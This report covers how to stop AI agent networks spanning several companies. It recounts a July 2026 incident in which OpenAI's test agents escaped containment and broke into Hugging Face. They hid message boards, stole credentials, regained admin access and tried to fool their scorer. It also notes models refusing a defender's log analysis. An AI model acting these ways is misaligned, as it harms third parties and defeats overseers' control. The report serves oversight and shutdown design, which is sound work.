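# Coordinated shutdown of AI agent networks that span several organizations

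## The problem of stopping agents that no single company runs

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, plans and takes actions through tools with limited human involvement. The model proposes a step, such as sending an email or paying an invoice. The software around it carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. An agent's operator is the organization that runs it and can directly switch it off. Agents of several operators form an agent network when they exchange messages, tasks, data or money. Coordinated shutdown means stopping such a network, or the harmful part of it.

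Stopping an agent that deals with other companies is harder than switching off a program, because its commitments to them remain. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a company whose agent negotiates for server hardware with suppliers' agents on an online marketplace. A manager authorizes $20,000, then realizes the figure should have been $10,000 and lowers the limit in the company's access system. By then the negotiation has started, and the agent checked its authority only at the beginning, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Switching the agent off a second later would not cancel the purchase, because the seller's agent has the order and may already have booked a freight company's agent to deliver it. The company would have to use the marketplace's dispute process.

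Agent networks that span several organizations are still new. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect even their own agents to one another. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers. A company can also join an agent network without meaning to. If a customer's agent contacts its help desk, the exchange includes an agent that the company does not run.

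### Why ending one agent can leave others running

Agents hand work to other agents. A coding agent, for example, may start several workers to do parts of a job in parallel, each a separate running program with its own instructions. Stopping the coding agent does not stop the workers, which keep running unsupervised unless someone has designed the system to prevent it.

Reid and colleagues list three precautions. With recursive shutdown, an agent that receives a stop signal passes it to every agent it has started. Time limits make an agent shut down after a set period, even if no stop signal arrives. Caps on the number of sub-agents and the computing resources they may use limit what any that keep running can do.

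All of this assumes that one organization controls the whole tree. If the delegate belongs to another company, the buyer can send it a stop order, a message telling agents or their operators to cease activity, but the other company controls the running program, its passwords and the machine. It would also be unwise for operators to make their agents obey every stop order they receive. In a documented case described in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger it had mistaken for its owner. Perez argues that the model's developer, the company that deploys it and the infrastructure provider can each stop part of the system, but none of them can stop all of it.

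### Three levels of shared governance

How much power anyone has to stop the agents depends on what rules their operators share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels, based on the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organization is in charge of every agent. It can use all the precautions above and give its staff authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools or roll back actions that the agent has prepared. The main constraint is human attention, since agents act faster than people can review. Permissions are also a weak spot, because a change made halfway through a task has to interrupt the running agent. A check at the start of the task will miss the change, as the server purchase shows.

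Under *federated governance*, several organizations put their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, which they may write together or accept from a platform such as a marketplace. Each operator can still switch off only its own agents, but the platform has controls that no participant has alone. It can suspend individual agents from trading and run circuit breakers, which automatically slow or pause activity when some total crosses a threshold. It can also impose a delay between an agent's decision and its effect, or a clearance period in which a person may still cancel. Reid and colleagues advise keeping some thresholds hidden so that agents cannot game them. These controls are limited once an action has crossed from one organization to another. If an agent has already committed its company to a deal or sent data to another organization, the company cannot reverse this alone,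 and the remedies depend on people and courts, which act more slowly than agents.

Platform operators, too, can stop an agent only on their own platforms. The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a digital workspace, eventually banned OpenAI's o3 after it had spread invented information for months. The ban was a remedy within the Village, but it did not apply anywhere else.

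In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no common authority, so nobody can enforce a shutdown across all of them. An operator still controls its own agents. It can cap their speed and spending and refuse to deal with unknown counterparties. Few other measures work reliably. Even withdrawing an agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use accounts and services) is unreliable, because without a central provider there is no dependable way to tell everyone who might accept a credential that it is no longer valid. Current systems work around this by making credentials expire quickly. Such a credential is in effect a lease, a permission to act that lapses unless someone renews it, and Reid and colleagues find that leases work poorly for long-running agents.

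The parts of a wider mechanism exist. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, software registries can roll back a bad release, and computer emergency teams coordinate responses to attacks. But according to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought operators together to connect these parts across platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted everyone.

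### Where a stop can act, and who holds the switch

Agents are easier to stop than the lack of a central switch suggests, because each one depends on many things outside itself. Perez illustrates this by distinguishing the model from the program that runs it. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, which a program with access to the email account must then execute. That program is ordinary software, so revoking its credential, closing the account or cutting its connection will halt it, whatever the model produces.

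Each such place is a stop point. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing for policymakers from the research center CSET, call these places "intervention levels" and the parties with technical control over them "intervention owners". The owner of a stop point need not be the company that developed the technology or the one that owns it. At every level some actions are surgical and others blunt. For an agent network, the stop points and their usual holders look roughly like this:

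| Stop point | Usual holder | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model service | The company that serves the model, either its developer or a cloud provider | Restrict one customer's access | Withdraw the model from everyone |
| Agent program | The operator | End one agent | End every agent that runs on the same software |
| Credentials | Whoever issued the account or key | Revoke one key | Suspend all of an operator's accounts |
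| Network link | Network and hosting companies, or the service at the other end | Block one internet address | Cut the connections among many addresses |
| Hardware | The data center's operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data center |

Broad shutdowns reach more agents, but they also affect more uninvolved users. Sometimes a company has no narrower option. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

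The best way to stop an agent depends on what has gone wrong. If a malicious customer is using a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address, restricting access to the model or disconnecting chips could be enough. An agent that has escaped containment without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader interventions at once, and more coordination among those who control them. Anyone who orders a stop therefore has to work out where the incident originates, the least disruptive intervention that would end it, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

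Those things are hard to find out quickly. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, halted an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing that the agents behind it were OpenAI's. Knowing which company runs the agents doesn't guarantee a fast response either. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* estimates that a developer who notices a serious problem in another firm's system might need hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them. ControlAI is an interested party because it campaigns for emergency shutdown powers, but nothing in the arrangements described so far would make the contact quick.

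Cutting the electricity is a weaker last resort than it appears. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut a data center's power fast enough to matter. It also cites two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Before cutting power, someone would also have to find the right data center.

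### How abruptly to stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop, then loses power. In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

Some systems have more than one way to stop because an abrupt stop can itself do harm. Perez explains that a running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and that a sudden halt may release them all at once. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. An escalator normally slows to a stop gradually so that riders do not fall forward, but its emergency button stops it immediately and can injure people.

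The categories carry over to agents fairly well. A category 0 stop ends an agent's program and revokes its keys at the same instant. This leaves no time for further harm, but also no time to clean up, so a payment may be left with no matching order. A category 1 stop would give the agent a short, fixed period to finish or cancel what it has begun, then end it regardless. The agent could still do harm during that period, so the final cut must not depend on its cooperation. A category 2 stop pauses the agent with its memory and access intact. Investigators can examine it and work can resume quickly, but anyone who can reach the controls can also restart it.

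None of the categories covers the tasks an agent has already scheduled or the instructions it has already sent. Perez notes that these remain after the system is halted, and that a clean stop has to close each of them in turn.

### Six questions to ask of any stop

Lawmakers have proposed "kill switches" for AI, but Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would trigger one, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Perez's scheme covers what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. A network with many operators also raises the questions of how the shutdown message travels and what happens afterward. Six questions are enough to cover the problem, and they apply equally well to a stock exchange, a railway or a network of AI agents.

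- What triggers the stop? It may be a measured value that crosses a threshold, a person's judgment, or a report from outside.
- How does it travel? A stop order can pass from agent to agent, go out from a center to all operators, or take effect at a shared stop point without the agents receiving anything.
- Who may order it, and how does the recipient check that the order is genuine?
- What happens when contact is lost? Many process plants use a design in which a loss of power or signal itself drives the plant toward a safe state. A lease does the same for an agent, which loses its permission if no renewal arrives. Without such a design, silence means that the activity continues.
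- What state does it leave? A freeze halts further action and keeps the present state. A rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state. Where an action cannot be erased, a compensating action, such as a refund, can offset it.
- How does activity resume, and on whose decision? Current rules on stopping AI, in Perez's reading, almost entirely neglect this one.

### Missed stops and false stops

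A stop can fail in two opposite ways. A missed stop is one that was needed but was not ordered, did not arrive or did not work. A false stop is one carried out without good cause, because of an error or an attack.

The escalator button, the simplest stop that Perez examines, can be pressed needlessly or left unpressed in an emergency. Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicize its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The local transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When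 the same escalator trapped a second person that July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little about the campaign's effect, but making a button more conspicuous encourages pranksters as well as rescuers to press it.

Automatic triggers have the same problem. A monitor that scores agents' activity for signs of danger will sometimes score harmless activity higher than harmful activity, so any threshold the operator sets will misclassify some cases. Lowering the threshold catches more real emergencies but also halts more harmless work.

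In an agent network, the choice also includes how many operators must agree to a stop. Suppose five operators watch the same activity and make errors independently. Each has a 1% chance of wrongly calling for a stop over some period, and a 20% chance of missing any real emergency. If any one of them can stop the network, all five would miss an emergency only about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵), but the chance of a false stop rises to nearly 5%. If all five must agree, false stops almost never happen, but 67% of real emergencies would not trigger a stop.

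A quorum, the number of participants whose agreement is enough to act, can be set between these extremes. If three of five operators must agree, the network misses about 6% of emergencies and stops falsely about once in 100,000 such periods, both better than with one operator. More evidence can therefore ease the trade-off. But this improvement depends on the operators erring independently, and those whose monitors run on similar AI models may well err together. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

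The arithmetic also holds only if mistakes are honest. If any single operator can halt the network, an attacker who deceives or controls one of them can halt it at will. This is a form of denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable. If all five operators must agree to a stop, the same attacker can block one that everyone else wants.

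## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software and had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. The counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Hugging Face had to stop agents it could not identify. Only OpenAI could switch them off, and it did not know they were attacking anyone.

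### Early warnings and a restart

The first warning came in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security monitor raised an alert about unusual network activity. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI writes that responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and saw that agents were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

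OpenAI had enough control to stop the incident but missed the chance. The monitor worked, the responders found the right test, and OpenAI could have ended it without asking anyone. The company now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The next interruption came late on July 4, when the agents' heavy traffic accidentally crashed the server. It ran JFrog's Artifactory, which supplied the agents with software packages. Responders investigating the outage found that an intruder had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by early July 6, and the tests resumed on July 7.

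The rebuild also erased the message board, though the people leading the response did not know the board existed. They had treated the event as a break-in to one server, so they repaired the server and restarted the tests. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new board. Wiping the server had not changed what the model had learned, and according to OpenAI, the agents that set up the new board had trained while the first one was in use.

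### Hugging Face stops an unknown attacker

The main intrusion ran from Saturday, July 11, to Monday, July 13, when Hugging Face cut the agents off. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. Hugging Face did not need to know who ran the agents to do any of this.

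Stopping the agents themselves required cooperation from whoever ran them or hosted their model. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16, it knew that agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used. If the model was hosted, its provider could have cut off the agents' access. If it was a model anyone could download, the attackers might have been running it on their own machines, with no provider to contact. Hugging Face informed the police, but it had no operator to send a stop order to.

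A safety measure in commercial AI models slowed Hugging Face's investigation. The company first tried to analyze its logs with these models, but they blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The models were Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The refusals were in effect small false stops that impeded the defender. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

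Revoking credentials protected Hugging Face but did not shut down the agents. METR found that some agents that were still running noticed their access had failed and waited. One thought the error came from an overloaded service and planned to continue once the service recovered. Over the next six days, agents in OpenAI's tests attacked OpenAI's own research systems.

The attack weakened before Hugging Face shut it out. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By that morning, none of the eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators was still running. METR suspects that some outside process ended them, but could not identify it. Losing the coordinators slowed the attack, but the remaining agents still copied Hugging Face source code the following night.

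On July 17, after learning of the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### The credentials that matched

OpenAI found its agents through a separate alert. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, its security monitor flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account. OpenAI had not yet connected the alert to Hugging Face.

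In the first hours of July 20, responders terminated six pods (units of running software) that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts. Later that day they blocked ExploitGym from running and sharply reduced the research system's internet access.

Responders also found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own intrusion, and that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI discovered it was responsible by asking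 Hugging Face to revoke credentials that had already been revoked. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day.

The shutdown took longer still, even though it involved a single company with full authority over its own models. By July 23 staff had reported every workload of the model family shut down. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it shut down a low-traffic version that the earlier sweep had missed.

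### Why it took several companies

Each stop point that somebody closed left something else working:

| What had to stop | Who could stop it | What that left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test runs | OpenAI | Keys and accounts that earlier agents had created |
| Access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Agents still running at OpenAI |
| A customer's program hosted by Modal | Modal or its customer | The agents' other routes to the internet |
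| The outside storage account | The account's owner or the storage company | Stolen credentials, valid until their issuers revoked them |
| Flaws in Artifactory | JFrog, then each company running its own copy | Credentials that the agents already held |

On July 19, agents running on a different model in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Ending a run removes its agents but not the keys they leave behind, which later agents can still use.

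Modal, a cloud computing company, was involved because the agents used one of its customers' programs as a relay. Modal's technology chief said that the customer had left the program open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face controlled the program, so on July 13 Hugging Face contacted Modal to have the agents locked out.

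JFrog had to act because only the maker of Artifactory could fix the product for all its users. It fixed its cloud service directly, but customers running their own copies had to install the update themselves. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of such repairs is now the leading factor in security. Events in early July suggest a limit to that argument. OpenAI rebuilt its server within about a day of discovering the break-in, and agents found another way out less than two days after that.

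### Pause requests between the agents

The agents also began sending one another stop orders, marked HOLD, VETO or STOP, as they got in each other's way on shared machines. No human had given any agent authority over the others, and many of these messages helped the attack. The messages are still useful evidence of how agents respond when another agent asks them to pause.

Some agents complied with holds and vetoes. During the intrusion, a coordinating agent asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy data. Another agent reasoned that it should respect the hold and wait for a go-ahead, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR describes an agent that wanted to email a dataset's owner through a system the agents had broken into. It asked the board for consent or a veto, and dropped the idea when it received a veto. A different agent noticed that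 many others were violating a hold but decided to keep to it.

Others did not comply. One agent complained that another's programs were blocking a shared queue and that the other agent had not answered its requests to pause. Another announced a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none arrived. Treating silence as consent makes little sense if the recipients have no time to read the message.

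An agent that had paused could also resume on very weak authority. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognized that nobody had authorized this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent proceeded as if it had permission.

Any agent could post under any name, so recipients could not tell whether an order was genuine. On July 13 one agent accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted action. An agent then introduced digital signatures, which let recipients check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. Recipients could use signatures to tell that two orders came from the same agent, but not whether that agent had the authority to give them. METR also found an agent that apparently trusted a signed message without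 checking the signature.

These anecdotes don't show how often agents obey, which would take controlled tests. METR had to rely on AI agents to search most of the transcripts, and it found their judgment often unreliable. Its search for agents that tried to warn a human was more systematic, because it covered every transcript METR had. Between three and six agents considered raising the alarm, but none tried. Some reasoned that they had no way to reach anyone outside, though they did not look for one.

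### What the two investigations cover

OpenAI and METR both published accounts of the incident on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers the security breach, including the systems affected, the dates and the response. METR and Redwood studied the agents' behavior, using about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

The two accounts broadly agree on the course of the intrusion but differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes that agents were looking online for solutions to their test, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The motive matters for shutdown because an agent that only wants an answer might quit once it has one. Agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the new board, but they kept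 going for days because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

OpenAI is the only source on the response, including the decision to let the test run in June, the delay on July 19 and the list of what responders shut down. This is because OpenAI limited METR's outside investigation to June 26 through July 13 and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, and almost everything METR reviewed dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report, though METR states that this removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it flags.

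### New rules for responders

OpenAI's most important change makes pausing the default when responders are unsure. In June, the test kept running because nobody had made the case for stopping it. Automated monitors now examine agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

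Paged responders may end an experiment themselves. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test if they fail to answer a severe alert. This works somewhat like a lease, since the test can continue only if a person responds. Other planned tools would halt all tests of one type across the company. A new protocol is meant to define who may pause activity, who tells affected companies and who approves a restart. The rule on restarts addresses the mistake of July 7 if whoever approves one checks the agents' behavior as well as the repaired server. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

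OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI tested its own system on an incident it had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitoring would perform in the next incident. Someone must also act on the page to stop the agents. The alert in June reached people who could have ended the test, but they chose not to. The 30-minute rule should make that choice rarer, but it will also pause some harmless tests that responders cannot clear in time.

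Nearly all of these changes apply inside OpenAI. They would help it find and stop its own agents sooner, but they would not give a company in Hugging Face's position a new way to contact an unknown operator.

### What a shared alert channel could have changed

A shared channel for reporting incidents between AI companies and the services their agents might reach would probably have made little difference before July 11. OpenAI's response leaders did not realize that they had anything to report except a flaw in Artifactory, and they had already told JFrog about that.

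After Hugging Face detected the attack, a channel that carried clues could have helped. Hugging Face had no one to send a stop order to, but it could have sent clues to everyone. It could have posted the names of servers and storage accounts in its logs, along with coded fingerprints of the stolen credentials, which let a company recognize a credential without learning it. Each AI company could then have searched its own records. Clues of this kind produced the match on July 20, although neither company had set out to find the other.

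The benefit would have depended on timing. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later published a full reconstruction, to which OpenAI contributed. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, with about 29% on the last two days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which puts detection on about July 11. OpenAI could have prevented that 29% if a match had led it to stop the agents that night. But Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests a later detection date and a smaller benefit.

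By comparison, if OpenAI had stopped the agents itself by the end of July 10, it would have prevented 72% of the actions. Counting actions is a crude way to measure harm, since one stolen key can do more harm than hundreds of failed attempts. Even so, on these numbers, early detection by the operator looks more effective than a warning from the victim.

The two companies may have had their best chance to share clues on July 17, after the intrusion, when they were already in contact. If Hugging Face had by then found the name of OpenAI's server in its logs, comparing clues would have revealed the link at once. OpenAI could then have stopped the tests two days sooner, before agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters.

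Even with a channel, though, Hugging Face would not have known whom to stop while the source was unknown. It could have asked every AI company to suspend its cybersecurity tests, but most would have had nothing to do with the attack. Each company would have had to weigh the certain interruption of its tests against a small chance that its own agents were responsible. Making such requests binding would have made false stops more likely. The channel would also have needed protection from the agents. By July 12 they held working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system, so they might have been able to read a warning sent through it or post a false one.

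## Agreeing on a stop when some operators may lie

A warning channel between AI companies would carry false messages as well as true ones. Suppose that seven operators, A to G, have agreed to halt their agents when a valid stop order arrives, and that up to two of them may lie or stay silent. An operator may lie because the company is dishonest, because its software is broken, or because intruders control its systems, as agents controlled OpenAI's package server in July. Computer scientists call such failures Byzantine faults, meaning that a participant may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different parties different things. The remaining operators are honest, which here means only that they follow the agreed procedure, so they can still be wrong about whether there is an emergency.

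### Two operators and an unreliable link

Even two honest operators cannot be certain of stopping together if their messages may get lost. The usual illustration is the two generals problem, in which two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy and will win only if both attack at the same time. The enemy may capture any messenger they send. One general proposes attacking at dawn. He won't attack until he knows that his message arrived, so the other general sends a confirmation. She doesn't know whether her confirmation arrived, so she needs a confirmation in return.

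No number of confirmations can guarantee that both generals attack together. If some exchange of messages could, there would be a shortest one that does. The enemy might capture the messenger carrying its last message. The general who sent him cannot tell, so he attacks anyway, and the other general must then attack without the message. The last message was therefore unnecessary and a shorter exchange would have worked, which is a contradiction.

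The generals face ruin if one of them attacks alone, but an operator can usually stop alone without serious harm. If A halts its agents and B never gets the order, a partial stop is normally better than none. Each operator can therefore stop as soon as it receives a valid order, without waiting to learn what the others have done, and A can keep resending the order to B. The difficulty returns when stopping alone does damage, for example when A's agent has paid for goods that B's agent has not yet shipped.

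### How many liars a group can tolerate

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be his. The paper proves that with ordinary messages, whose contents the sender controls completely, these conditions can be met only if more than two-thirds of the participants are loyal. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars, so it takes seven operators to tolerate two.

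Three operators cannot always agree on a stop if one of them may lie. Suppose A tells B to stop, but C reports that A told it to continue. B cannot tell whether C is lying or A sent two different orders, because it sees the same messages in both cases. B must obey A and stop if C is the liar, so it must also stop if A is the liar. By the same reasoning, C must continue if A told it to continue. When A is the liar, B and C therefore do opposite things even though both are honest. The same problem arises with six operators and two liars. If a procedure worked in that case, three operators could use it by each playing the parts of two, but the three-operator case has no solution.

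Signatures remove this ambiguity. If nobody can forge A's signature, C can show B the signed order it received, and two conflicting orders signed by A prove that A lied. Lamport and colleagues showed that signed messages let a group cope with any number of traitors. Coping with two traitors takes three rounds of messages, in which each recipient signs the order and passes it on.

That result depends on timing, however. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives and that a recipient can detect when one is missing, which requires a deadline. Operators that communicate over the internet may not have a reliable one. Decentralized Thoughts (2020), a blog on distributed computing, notes that the 3f + 1 limit still applies under partial synchrony, where messages eventually start arriving on time but nobody knows when. If there are six operators and two may never reply, each operator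 has to act after hearing from four. Two groups of four can have just two members in common, and both may be liars who told each group something different. With seven operators, each waits for five, and any two groups of five share at least three members, at least one of whom is honest.

### Why a vote can hang

Adding members does not guarantee that a vote will end. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no agreement procedure can guarantee a decision in a fully asynchronous system if even one participant may crash. The result holds even if no participant lies and every message eventually arrives. Messages may take arbitrarily long and participants have no synchronized clocks, so they cannot tell a crashed member from a slow one.

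The proof has two steps. First, any such procedure has an undecided starting position, meaning one from which both outcomes are still possible. Second, from any undecided position, some order of delivering the messages leads to another undecided position without withholding any message forever. An unlucky sequence of delays can therefore keep the group undecided indefinitely.

Suppose six of the seven operators have voted on whether to end a stop, three each way, and G has not answered. If they wait for G, they may wait forever. If they go ahead without it, G's vote may already have reached some of them but not others, and the two groups would count different totals.

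Operators can still reach agreement despite this result, which only rules out a guarantee that they will. If they can assume that every message arrives within ten seconds, a longer silence means that G has failed, and they can continue without it. That assumption may sometimes be wrong, so practical systems limit the harm when it is. Paxos, a widely used agreement procedure for machines that may crash but do not lie, never produces two different decisions, however long messages take. As Malkhi, Lamport and Zhou (2008) explain in *Stoppable Paxos*, delays can only keep it from making progress. Fischer and colleagues also mention requiring only that the group decide with probability 1, which later procedures achieve by making random choices.

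A vote to stop the network may stall while the network is in trouble, which could be when operators most need to stop it. Some blockchains have halted because their validators could not assemble a quorum. Operators would rather have a way to stop that does not depend on a vote.

### Reliable broadcast, step by step

Gabriel Bracha published such a procedure, called reliable broadcast, in the 1980s. One operator sends an order to all the others. If the sender is honest, every honest operator eventually acts on the order. If the sender lies, either no honest operator acts or all of them eventually act on the same order. Because the procedure does not guarantee a decision in every case, the 1985 result does not apply to it.

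With seven operators and up to two liars, it works as follows. Operators count their own messages along with everyone else's.

1. A sends its stop order to all operators.
2. Each operator sends everyone an echo of the first order it receives from A. It echoes only once.
3. An operator that has matching echoes from five operators sends everyone a "ready" message. It also does so if it has matching ready messages from three operators, even without the five echoes.
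4. An operator with matching ready messages from five operators carries out the order.

No operator has to wait for more than five messages, because two of the seven may be silent. Five echoes are enough to prevent conflicting orders, since any two groups of five share at least one honest operator, and an honest operator echoes only once. Three ready messages include at least one from an honest operator, so the liars cannot start a stop by themselves. Five ready messages include at least three from honest operators, and those three reach everyone. Every honest operator then sends its own ready message, so they all receive the five they need.

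For n operators, of which up to f may lie, *Order Fairness Evaluation of DAG-based ledgers* (2025) gives the thresholds as ⌊(n + f)/2⌋ + 1 echoes, f + 1 ready messages to join and 2f + 1 ready messages to act. With seven operators and two liars, the thresholds are 5, 3 and 5.

Now suppose A is lying and G is helping it. A orders B, C and D to stop their trading agents, and orders E and F to stop their payment agents. B, C and D echo the trading order, and E and F echo the payments order. Even if A and G both echo the payments order, it gets only four echoes and fails. The trading order can reach five echoes, but only if A and G both echo it.

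If the liars send those echoes to everyone, all five honest operators send ready messages and stop their trading agents, including E and F, which never received that order from A. If the liars send nothing, neither order reaches five echoes and nobody stops. The liars can also echo the trading order to B alone. B then sends a ready message, but it cannot act on the order until at least two more honest operators send theirs, and those three messages are enough for the remaining honest operators to send ready messages too. The liars can therefore delay the order or make it fail, but they cannot permanently leave some honest operators stopped and others running.

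A failed order does little harm here, because any honest operator that sees the danger can broadcast its own. The exchange also requires fairly few messages. The seven operators send 90 in total, while the 1982 procedure for unsigned messages needs 156 in the same case.

Reliable broadcast does not check whether the stop is justified, however. If A sends the same baseless order to everyone, everyone obeys it.

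### How many signatures a stop should need

One remedy is a stop certificate, an order that takes effect only when k of the n operators have signed it. If f operators are liars, k must be at least f + 1, so that they cannot sign a certificate on their own, and at most n − f, so that they cannot block a stop by refusing to sign. With seven operators and two liars, k can be 3, 4 or 5.

The choice within that range determines which mistakes are more common. Suppose the five honest operators have the independent error rates used earlier (1% per period for false alarms, 20% for missed emergencies), and the two liars sign every false stop and refuse to sign any real one.

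| Signatures needed | Chance of a false stop per period | Emergencies missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.9% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

If the period is one day, requiring three signatures allows a false stop about every three weeks, and requiring four allows one about every three years. But the four-signature rule also misses a quarter of emergencies. Better monitoring would help more than changing the number of signatures required. If each honest operator missed only 5% of emergencies, the four-signature rule would miss about 2%. An operator that sees a danger can always halt its own agents while it collects signatures from the others.

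A certificate also lets recipients check the signatures themselves, so it doesn't matter whether the messenger is honest. It should name exactly what is to stop and carry a serial number, so that nobody can reuse an old certificate. None of this protects against an order signed with stolen keys.

### Does a stop need less agreement than a restart?

The 1985 result suggests that a stop nobody can take back might need only reliable broadcast, while a restart would need full agreement. If that is right, a troubled network can still stop, and a restart vote that never finishes would at worst leave it stopped.

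*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) describes a theorem that a distributed program can reach consistent results without coordination exactly when it is monotonic, meaning that new information can add to its earlier conclusions but never overturn them. In one of the paper's examples, computers look for a deadlock, a circle of processes that are all waiting for one another. They can announce the deadlock as soon as they find the circle, because no later information can undo it. In another, computers look for data that is no longer used, and they must hear from every machine before declaring any, because one unseen reference would prove them wrong.

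A stop resembles the deadlock in that each operator's list of valid stop certificates only grows, and the order in which they arrive does not matter. Two operators with different lists merge them. With certificates, the operators don't need the echo rounds. Any operator that receives a valid certificate stops and passes it on. If operator A signs two conflicting stop orders and both gather enough signatures, the operators obey both.

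Like the search for unused data, a restart depends on the absence of something, in this case any stop still in force. Another certificate may be on its way, so the operators have to close the list of stops before they restart. In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) calls this kind of irrevocable decision a commitment, and gives the example of a registrar who closes the polls while ballots are still out. It would help if each restart order listed the stop orders it lifts. Otherwise, five operators might sign a restart that cancels a stop they had not heard of.

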